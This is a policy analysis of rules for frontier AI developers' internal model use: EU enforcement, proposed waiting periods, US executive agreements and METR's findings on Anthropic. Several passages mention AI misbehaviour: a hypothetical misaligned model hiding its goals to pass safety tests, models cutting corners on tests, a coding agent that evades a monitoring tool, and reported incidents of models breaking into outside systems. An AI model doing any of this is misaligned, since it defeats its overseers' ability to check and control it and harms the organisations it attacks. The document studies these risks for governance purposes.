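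Incident reporting depends less on whether a model is released. The Code requires signatories to report serious incidents throughout a model's lifecycle, and Kwon and Casper read this as including a serious cybersecurity breach by a model the company never releases. Such reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's July incident was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be. California's law, by contrast, may not have required a report for the July incident.

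### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

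These penalties work best against companies that sell things. Losing access to the European market would seriously harm OpenAI or Anthropic, but not Alder, which has no customers there. If Alder also had no turnover, the most it could owe would be €15 million, roughly what it spends in a day.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Huxiu links them to the summer's incidents and lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the recipients. *Model access is a supply chain* (2026), a blog post by the company Unless, states that the Commission named no recipients. According to the post, the AI Office asked how companies prevent the theft of their models, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use once a model is public. Answers about theft and evaluators could reveal information about in-house models, but none of the reported questions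 is directly about what a company's own staff do with an unreleased model.

The Commission says it will base enforcement on its guidelines, but they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The question could well reach the court if the Commission took action over an in-house model and the developer challenged the decision. Until the court rules, a developer with European staff has good reason to treat its in-house systems as covered, though it can fairly argue that the models inside them are not.

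## The case for limiting the use of new models in AI research

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the American state laws set an earliest date at which a company may use a new model to help develop its successor. They mostly leave the timing to the company and require it to explain its reasoning. Since the summer of 2026, people inside and outside the industry have argued that this is too weak once models do much of the work of building their successors. They want the law to control when a new model may start doing AI research.

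### Why a report may come too late

By default, California receives a summary of internal use every three months. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before its limited release, so a model could go from first internal use to release between two summaries, and help design its successor in that time. An official alarmed by the next summary would be reading about work already done, and SB 53 gives officials no power to stop the work that remains.

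Research is also speeding up. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold its own safety policy sets for dramatic acceleration, while the company says only that it "may imminently" do so. If a company does two years of research in one, a reporting schedule designed for the old pace gives officials about half as much warning.

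Another argument is that testing a model before public release may come too late. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, describes a scenario in which a company lets a misaligned model automate its research. That model shapes the goals of its successor, which may be capable enough to hide those goals and pass its safety tests. The company would have needed to catch the problem before the first model began the research.

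This scenario is speculative, but the order matters for ordinary faults too. If a model cuts corners on tests, and the company uses it to write the tests for its next model, the next model's good scores are less reliable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* accepts that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control of AI systems.

### The employees' letter

OpenAI's July incident turned the case for such limits into a public campaign. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause its model training.

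A week after OpenAI disclosed the incident, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on July 28, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A day later, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) put the number above 1,200. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company and said the world may at some point need to slow down, in a statement quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

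The signatories asked for the ability to slow down but did not propose a particular rule or date, so their letter is weak evidence for any of the designs below. It does explain why they look to governments. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* quotes a passage saying that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

### Amodei's speed limit

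Amodei had moved from signing a letter to drafting principles by the autumn. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, outlines a law based on five principles:

- Companies would assess a model's risks each time they start training it or using it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
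- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models.
- Embedded evaluators would work inside each company with access close to an employee's.
- A "speed limit" would delay the use of new models to improve later ones.
- The government could block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability levels without matching gains in safety and security.

Amodei still opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. Parekh notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

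The new idea for internal use is a speed limit. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not be used to help improve future frontier models, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei compares the limit to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. He is trying to distinguish mundane uses, such as writing code to filter training data, from a future in which models build their successors without any human involvement or understanding.

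A fixed wait is easier to enforce than the fifth principle, which would require officials to judge whether a model's safety had kept up with its abilities. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. To enforce a wait, a regulator only needs to track how much time has passed and test whether the new model is much stronger.

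The waiting period would presumably start when training ends, as it does in Anthropic's version. The limit covers only work that makes future models more capable, so the company could still use the new model for accounting or safety research and sell it to customers.

A company could try to avoid the limit by improving its model in ten small steps, none of them "significant" alone. It could also describe a research project as routine engineering. A law whose limit starts when training ends must also cover versions used before then, as early versions of Claude Mythos Preview were.

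### Wang's filing rule

Anna Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, deals with that problem by applying the rule to individual checkpoints. The developer computes a hash of a checkpoint's weights, a short fingerprint that would change if the weights changed, and files it with an auditor. For a fixed number of calendar days after filing, the developer may use the checkpoint only for safety testing. Wang would start with 10 days and perhaps work up to 90, because some problems, such as those that appear in swarms of agents or on very long tasks, are harder to find in a short test.

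This rule blocks far more than Amodei's. Staff could not even use the checkpoint to draft emails. But the company could keep training it, since Wang does not count that as internal use. Wang considered blocking further training too, but thought developers would respond by saving fewer checkpoints for testing. Better training methods would also accumulate during the delay, which could make the next jump in capability larger.

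The rule would have two main exemptions. It would not apply to models below a certain level of capability. In an emergency, the auditor could clear one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, for example if a harmful model was already causing damage and the developer had a patched model that could counter it. A standards body or the legislature would then confirm or revoke that decision.

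Wang's test for coverage also makes it harder to avoid the rule through a series of small improvements. A model family comes under the rule once any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Small improvements would add up because each checkpoint is compared with that model, not with the version just before it.

The obvious way to cheat is to stretch the definition of "safety testing". A company could give a new checkpoint fifty open research problems, call this an evaluation of its research ability, and keep the answers. The fingerprint also covers only the weights, so a company could test a checkpoint with modest tools and then connect it to the training cluster once the wait was over.

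### Nine months, or public release

The AI Futures Project has suggested a much longer delay, in a list of tentative ideas in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). As Wang summarizes it, only AIs trained at least nine months earlier could conduct or assist AI research. The rule would not restrict other uses, but on a plain reading it would cover safety research, since that is also AI research.

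In early December 2026, this rule would have let Anthropic's researchers use the early version of Claude Mythos Preview that they had in February. It would almost certainly have barred them from using Claude Fable 5, which the company released in June.

A company might get around the rule by updating an old model. Suppose Alder, the invented company that releases nothing, trained a model ten months ago and fine-tuned it last week. If the model still counts as old, Alder can keep adding new training to it, but if it counts as new, even a small repair would put it out of use for nine months. The rule's drafters would have to decide how much retraining restarts the nine-month wait. Alder could also give the old model better tools and more inference compute without changing its weights.

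In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, Brinton (2026) proposes that companies use only publicly released models for internal R&D. There would be no fixed wait, so research use could begin on the day of release. Brinton mainly wants outsiders to be able to see an acceleration in AI research while it is happening. Brinton estimates that between late February and late September 2026, Anthropic's internal models were an average of about 5 points ahead of its public ones on the capability index in METR's report. The rule would remove that gap for models used in research, though Brinton doesn't think it would slow progress enough by itself.

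The obvious weakness is the definition of "release". A company could sell a weakened version of its model, or set the price so high that nobody buys it. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* raises both problems for a related proposal. *Model access for third parties* describes a less obvious problem, which is that outsiders get the model with refusals and other restrictions that don't apply to the company's staff.

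### One model under the four rules

Suppose Alder changes its policy and plans to release its next model. On February 1, 2027, it saves a checkpoint that is already much stronger than its current model and files the checkpoint's fingerprint. Training ends on March 1, when Alder files the fingerprint of the final version. Alder releases the model to the public on July 1.

| Rule | First day the final model may do capabilities research | Ordinary office work before then? | Safety research before then? |
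|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's speed limit | April 30 (60 days) to May 30 (90 days) | Yes | Yes |
| Wang's filing rule | March 11 (10 days) to May 30 (90 days) | No | Safety testing only |
| AI Futures Project's nine months | December 1 | Yes | Apparently not |
| Brinton's released-models rule | July 1 | Yes | Apparently not |

With a 10-day wait, Wang's rule would let Alder use the final model for capabilities research seven weeks earlier than Amodei's would. Alder could start using the February checkpoint on February 11, while it was still training the final version. The strength of Wang's rule is that it requires some testing before any use, so its value depends on how good that testing is.

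If Alder cancelled the release, the dates under the first three rules would stay the same, but Brinton's rule would keep the model out of research indefinitely. A company with a plan like Safe Superintelligence's would have to do its research with other companies' models or without AI.

### What Anthropic has done voluntarily

Anthropic has adopted a short version of the speed limit as an experiment. Whenever it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will keep that model out of capabilities research for 14 days. Parekh says the wait does not apply to safety and security work. In the Alder example, a 14-day wait would end on March 15.

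Two weeks is too short for the kind of evaluation that outsiders recommend. Under the EU's Code of Practice, as quoted in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks, and two weeks has only ten business days. METR had access to GPT-5 for about four weeks before its release in 2025 and spent three of them on active evaluation.

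Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January at the earliest, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay. Parekh reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, and has paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

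Postponing one training run delays dangerous capabilities by much less than the length of the postponement. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The six weeks may still be worthwhile for security if the company uses them to set up protections for the model's weights before the weights exist.

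The release pause could even work against the speed limit's purpose. It keeps new models from the public but not from Anthropic's staff, who can use them for capabilities research after two weeks. If the pause lasts, the company's internal models will move further ahead of the ones outsiders can examine.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the whole offer hopelessly inadequate. He particularly objects that Anthropic won't adopt the 60 to 90 days it recommends for everyone unless its competitors do the same. He argues that a company that believes its work might destroy the world should take every chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do. Amodei could reply that a company that falls behind loses its influence over the others. That is a reason to put the longer wait into law, where it would bind OpenAI too, but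 it is a weak defence of 14 days, since Anthropic could probably have waited 20 or 30 without losing its place.

### Safety researchers need good models too

A new model may be the best available tool for finding security flaws or studying how models misbehave, so a law that keeps it out of research would slow safety work along with other research. *Beware delaying public deployment* acknowledges a related cost, since internal use might help a company assess how well its model is aligned. But the paper favors learning this in settings where less is at stake than in AI research.

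Amodei's version largely avoids the problem by restricting only capabilities research. For two or three months, Alder's safety team would have a better model than the colleagues building the next one, which seems a good arrangement. This version is hard to enforce because someone has to decide whether a project counts as safety or capabilities research, and a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may count as both. Wang's rule and the nine-month rule require fewer of these decisions but hold back a larger amount of useful work.

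How much a delay harms safety research depends on its length. During a 10-day wait, safety researchers can carry on with the previous model and lose little, but capabilities researchers can do the same, so the wait does little to slow them. A nine-month wait would slow both kinds of research considerably, so a law requiring one would need an exemption for safety research and a way to police that exemption.

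### Pressure to release early

Brinton's rule gives a company a reason to release its model, since nobody can use the model for research until it is released. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to choose between doing research without Claude Mythos Preview, its best model, and releasing it to the public despite considering its hacking abilities too dangerous.

Brinton's post replies in its title that a model unsafe for the public is also unsafe for AI research. This is only partly convincing, because the dangers differ. A model might behave well for a company's engineers and still help a stranger attack a hospital's computers. *Beware delaying public deployment* makes the better case for early release, arguing that public use shows people what AI can do, gives defenders access to strong tools, and stops a small group from keeping the best models to itself. The post concedes that holding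 a dangerous model back probably reduces misuse in the short term, but leaves open whether it does so in the medium term. It tentatively concludes that companies shouldn't delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use.

That conclusion is also a criticism of laws triggered by a model's release. A company can postpone California's transparency report by keeping a new model in-house a little longer. The same would be true, on a larger scale, of the government approval the MONITOR Act would require.

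Releasing a model with added safeguards, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5, may not solve Brinton's problem, because a regulator would have to decide whether the safeguarded version counts as a release. If it does, staff could do research with an unrestricted model that the public has never been able to use. If it doesn't, the company has a reason to remove the safeguards.

*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* suggests that once a company starts using a model internally, it should have to give access to researchers at rival companies, and possibly to trusted evaluators. This would carry less risk of misuse by the public than a public release. It would also make automating research less attractive, since rivals would benefit from the same model. But the post says that sharing would probably speed up AI progress overall in the short term by helping companies that had fallen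 behind.

The waits proposed by Wang and the AI Futures Project don't reward early release, because the waiting period passes whether or not anyone outside the company has the model. Amodei's proposal creates mild pressure to release early, since a model that can't do capabilities research can still earn money, and a company might want customers to have it sooner. Mandatory testing before release, which Amodei also proposes, would help counter that pressure.

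### Whether a short wait matters

Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested his November proposal against that aim, using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. They found that a 60-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers keep using the best model already allowed, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

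Lifland reports similar figures for earlier milestones.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians, and Lifland stresses that the range of outcomes for the longer wait is wide. That estimate also assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Amodei's wait would apply only to significantly stronger models, so its effect would probably be smaller. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they do not confirm each other.

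Häggström uses simpler arithmetic and gets a longer total delay from the 14-day wait. If six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the point of no return, six 14-day waits add up to 84 days. He deliberately assumes that no progress happens during each wait. Gould and Bostock get a lower figure, 37 days, because they assume that research continues during the waits.

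The wait has more effect when progress is fast, as a simplified example shows. Suppose better models double the speed of Alder's research every six months. Researchers who must use a model 60 days behind the newest would work at about 80% of the speed they could reach with the newest one. If the speed doubled every month, they would work at only about 25%. For a 14-day wait, the figures are about 95% and 72%. So a wait that slows a company only a little in ordinary times would slow it considerably during a runaway acceleration, as Amodei's comparison with a control rod suggests. It would not stop the acceleration, and 60 days might still be far too short.

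Lifland supports the idea for much the same reason, calls Anthropic's 14 days "non-negligible", and sees some value in practising the technique before it is needed. But the AI Futures Project wants a longer wait, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Amodei's proposal could lead to a longer wait, because an agency could extend the 60 to 90 days without a new law. Competition with China would limit how long the wait could become, although *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America's roughly ninefold lead in AI compute gives it room to slow down somewhat.

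A government that wanted a year's delay could also limit the compute used for research rather than the age of the models. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose requiring companies to disclose how they divide their compute, having an independent auditor check the figures, and then capping the share that goes to capabilities research. In their illustration, that share falls from 64% to 19%, and much of the difference goes to serving customers. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Unlike a waiting period, the cap would slow research with old models as well as new ones. It would also interfere much more in how companies run their business, and Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover unless a more durable agreement followed.

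## The case against new legal duties: voluntary controls and government agreements

The Trump administration prefers agreements with AI companies to laws that bind them. In June 2026 it set up a voluntary government review of new models before release, and in September it persuaded six companies to sign a promise about their internal controls. There are good reasons to prefer agreements, and some of them apply most strongly to internal use.

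### What companies know

A company's engineers know what an internal model can access, what changed in it last night and which alerts have been false alarms. A regulator learns these things later, mostly from the same engineers. Suppose Alder, the invented developer that releases nothing, finds that its coding agent has learned to avoid a monitoring tool. Its staff could replace the tool the same afternoon. If a regulation required that tool, Alder would have to keep running it until officials changed the regulation.

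Companies also have selfish reasons to be careful. An agent with access to the training cluster could ruin months of Alder's work, which Alder would want to prevent even without a law. Anthropic held its 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview because it feared for its own infrastructure. But this incentive is weaker when the damage falls on somebody else, as it did when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

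Detailed rules also become outdated quickly. The compute threshold in SB 1047 would probably have missed o1-mini, which OpenAI released the same month Newsom vetoed the bill. Companies can revise a voluntary standard much faster than a legislature can amend a statute. This is a good argument against writing particular tests or thresholds into law, but a weaker one against requiring logs or a responsible officer, since those duties would have made as much sense in 2023 as they do now.

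The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) adds that state laws create an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime". This complaint has little force so far for internal use, because California, New York and Illinois word their framework duties almost identically.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, after declining to sign an earlier version on May 21. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he had worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. The earlier draft gave the government 90 days to examine a model, according to Tom's Hardware, and the final order cut this to 30.

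The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told officials to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is still developing would qualify. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before release, and the two sides then choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early. Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorizes a mandatory licence or approval.

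The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to "other trusted partners", which can be much earlier than public release, the date news reports generally use. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, went to partners on April 7, so if the order had been in force, the government's access could have started on March 8. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since February 24, 12 days earlier. If Anthropic had decided to keep the model in-house, there would have been no planned release to count back from, and so no review.

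The order's test also measures only hacking ability, so a model that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at hacking could fall outside it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the resulting framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. Officials might therefore be able to count automated AI R&D as a national security risk, though outsiders can't tell whether they do.

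Companies have cooperated. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI Will Let The US Government Review Its AI Models Before Release* that OpenAI said within days that it would take part. Forlini (2026) adds in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 in July, and that Google gave officials early access to a cybersecurity model.

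However, Forlini also reports that in June the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, effectively taking them off the market until the company strengthened their security. After that, a developer may not feel free to refuse a review. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The use of export controls supports the view that the government can act quickly under existing law, but taking a product off the market would not threaten Alder.

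### Would the review limit what staff can do?

Axios reported in August that employees would have only limited access to a model during the 30-day review, and that it would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean that a company's own staff would have to stop or reduce their use of the model while officials evaluated it. If so, the framework would be the first federal restraint on internal deployment, though a voluntary one.

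Another reading fits the order better, because the order makes the government's access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity and "insider-risk". High-security storage, access logs and limits on employees would make sense as ways to prevent theft of the copy under review. "Employees" might then mean officials and the few company staff who handle that copy, and the limits would not affect anyone else at the company. Axios relied on unnamed people whom officials had briefed, and its report doesn't specify whose employees it means.

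The framework's text would probably settle the question, but the White House had still not published it when Conner wrote in mid-October. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) had asked Trump on September 9 to publish it.

Even if Nolan is right, the restraint would be narrow. Axios reports that officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to public release as possible. By then, staff might have been using earlier versions for weeks, and they could presumably go back to one during the review. There is too little evidence to treat the framework as a limit on internal use.

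### The accord of September 29

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence more plausibly covers what happens inside a company. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Six companies signed the accord with Trump on September 29, 2026: OpenAI (Greg Brockman, its president), Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), xAI (Elon Musk) and Nvidia (Jensen Huang).

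Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company promises four layers of controls and audits:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment", and make sure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
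- an independent external auditor or evaluator who makes the same check from outside
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that problems get fixed.

These promises apply to the company rather than to any one model, which is close to what Ball and Ramakrishnan want from entity-based regulation. They also take effect during training, well before the release that would trigger most product laws. But "deployment" is ambiguous. If it means what "deploy" means in SB 53, making a model available to a third party, then a finished model that only staff use is neither in training nor deployed. The promise about hacking avoids this gap because it applies to a company's models generally.

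The accord covers only part of what reformers want for internal use. It includes monitoring and makes particular people responsible. It doesn't require developers to assess risks before staff start using a model, protect model weights or report to the government. The first layer lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples of what to monitor, but not automated AI R&D.

The accord has no legal force either. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. The accord's text does say it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while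 David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

California's SB 53 could unintentionally give the promises some legal force, because it requires a large frontier developer to follow its own published framework. If OpenAI wrote the four layers into its framework and then dropped the auditor without publishing the change, the Attorney General could sue.

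### Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

When Amodei proposed binding rules in November, including a waiting period before new models may help build their successors, Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage, often by making it harder for smaller rivals to compete.

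The worry is reasonable. Suppose that outside testers, secure facilities and compliance staff cost $50 million a year. That is less than 1% of Alder's budget but a third of the $150 million spent by Birch, the invented startup. Large companies can also send experts to every meeting where officials discuss what counts as adequate testing. The same Axios article reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown. When an industry's leaders agree that it needs regulation, that is a reason to check who would pay for it.

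Amodei's plan partly addresses this, because its rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and Birch would be exempt. The proposed waiting period might even help companies that are behind. It would apply to models with significantly greater capabilities, so it would delay the leader's newest model while a rival caught up using models the rule didn't cover. Many supporters of binding rules, such as ARI and the AI Now Institute, also have no AI business to protect.

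The objection is harder to answer for a company that comes under the rules later. If Birch reached the frontier in 2029, it would have to meet standards that Anthropic and OpenAI had helped write around their own methods. A legislature could reduce this problem by requiring companies to show results, such as that an agent can't open forbidden files, instead of requiring the incumbents' procedures.

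A bigger problem for Sacks is that voluntary arrangements are at least as easy to capture. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the review framework before officials finished it. Companies not invited to the August briefing could not find out what the framework contained. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) points out that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. Nolan reports that smaller companies fear customers will move to closed models that look "government-approved".

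Some opponents of regulation agree. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was heading for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy. Congress has to publish its bills, so Birch can at least read them and object.

### Competition with China

The administration's other main fear is that slowing American companies would help Chinese ones. Nolan notes that open models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot keep coming "uncomfortably close" to the American frontier. The US government can't make those companies wait, so delaying only American companies would shrink America's lead.

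Some legal duties would use up more of America's lead over China than others. Keeping logs or appointing a board committee would slow research very little, but a waiting period would slow it more. Lifland's median estimate was that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. That would use up about a third of a six-month lead, or about a twelfth of a two-year lead. Parrack's estimate of a ninefold advantage in compute suggests that America has some room for delay. Tighter security would help preserve the lead, since a company loses much of its lead if Chinese spies steal its best model's weights.

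This argument applies equally to voluntary and legal restraint. If Anthropic delays a model by 60 days, Chinese developers gain the same 60 days whether Congress ordered the delay or Anthropic chose it. Someone who thinks any delay is unacceptable should therefore object to both. But if a short delay is worthwhile, a rule that applies to every American developer is preferable, because careful companies that delay voluntarily lose ground to their American rivals as well as to China.

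Supporters of a slowdown would add that being first is worth much less if the leading company can't control what it has built. Many also want an international agreement. Whether China would sign one and keep to it is probably the most important unknown, and neither side has much evidence about it.

### What the signatories had done by December

The accord had no deadlines when the companies signed it. In mid-October the administration's AI task force formally adopted its charter, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported. On December 3 the task force met the six companies and agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out. (The December list names SpaceX where the September one named xAI.)

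| Date | Commitment | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's powers |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | What the auditor may see, and when the audit must finish |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How far ahead the roadmap's dates may be |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Whether the six companies' standards must match |
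| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | What happens if the committee doesn't meet |

No deadline had arrived as of December 6, so no company had missed one. But a promise to hire an auditor by the end of the year suggests that some signatories still didn't have a suitable one two months after signing. Others had already done something similar. Anthropic, for example, had let METR place a tester inside the company.

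The deadlines are poorly sequenced. An auditor who starts work in early January may have no minimum standards to check against until the end of the month. The board committees are supposed to review compliance by the day the standards are due, probably before any auditor has reported. That review date is also only a goal, since *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" have the committees meet.

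Under the accord, the auditors report to the board committee. Nothing in the four layers requires a company to publish the findings or send them to the government, and the accord sets no penalty for ignoring them. It also leaves open who counts as independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a loophole in the accord's outside assessments and asks who audits the auditors. Desai's company sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules about who may perform them, but the question is fair. The Illinois law's rules on auditors' independence address part of it.

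One clear advantage of the accord over the Illinois law is speed. If the companies keep their word, each will have an outside auditor about a year before Illinois requires an audit.

### Can one company hold back alone?

The case for voluntary control depends on companies acting on what they know, even when that hurts their business. The evidence that they do is mixed. Anthropic has delayed a training run and adopted a 14-day wait. Basu reports that on the day of the accord, Altman said OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". But Basu also cites a *New York Times* report from the same day that, months before OpenAI's models started breaking into other organizations' systems, people inside the company had raised safety concerns and executives had dismissed them. If the report is right, some people at OpenAI knew enough to worry, but this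 did not change what the company did.

Competition can have this effect even on a well-meaning company. Suppose that Alder values the safety benefit of a month's extra testing at $100 million. The month would cost Alder $50 million if its rivals tested too, but $200 million if it tested alone and fell behind. Testing is then worthwhile only if Alder thinks its rivals are more than two-thirds likely to test too. If every company is less confident than that, none tests, though all would be better off if they all did.

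A law could solve this problem by requiring every company to test. A voluntary agreement could too, but only if each company could see that the others were complying. Private audits don't help much with that, because OpenAI can't read what Google's auditor tells Google's board. Publishing even a short summary of each audit would make the agreement more useful to the companies themselves.

In the meantime, companies will probably keep the promises that burden them little. Anthropic's record fits this pattern, since it adopted a short wait on its own but not the long one it recommends for everyone. An auditor, an internal team and a board committee are cheap for companies of this size. If all six signatories set them up on time, Congress could require the same of every frontier developer at little extra cost to those six. The requirement would also cover companies such as Microsoft, which attended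 the August meeting on the review framework but didn't sign the accord.

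## Does internal use create risks that release rules miss?

Whether Congress should go beyond the accord depends first on how much danger a model poses before anyone outside the company can use it. Supporters of new duties claim that companies' internal models are well ahead of the ones they sell, that these internal models speed up AI research, and that a model can do harm before its developer releases it. Someone could accept any one of these claims and doubt the others, and the evidence for them is uneven.

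### How far ahead the internal models are

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed eleven weeks of work at the company. METR had earlier placed a tester inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR did not request or receive access to try the unreleased models, so it relied on the company's records and staff.

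METR lists four models that Anthropic had not released, so someone who followed only product launches would have missed them. Anthropic trained one in 2022 and the other three between July and October 2026. To put them on the same timeline as the released models, METR used the date when most Anthropic employees could first use each one.

METR compared the models using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score. The method estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model by finding the values that best fit all the results, so it can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the group, says Anthropic's version uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic's scores can't be compared directly with the ones Epoch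 AI publishes because the internal and public data overlap too little.

The newest of the four, "Model 4", scored 178.6, according to 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a Chinese news report on METR's findings. Two models that Anthropic had released, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, scored 174.5 and 172.5.

These scores fit the average gap of about 5 points that Brinton calculated from METR's chart. The gap rises to 5.4 points after an adjustment for the period when Claude Fable 5 was off the market.

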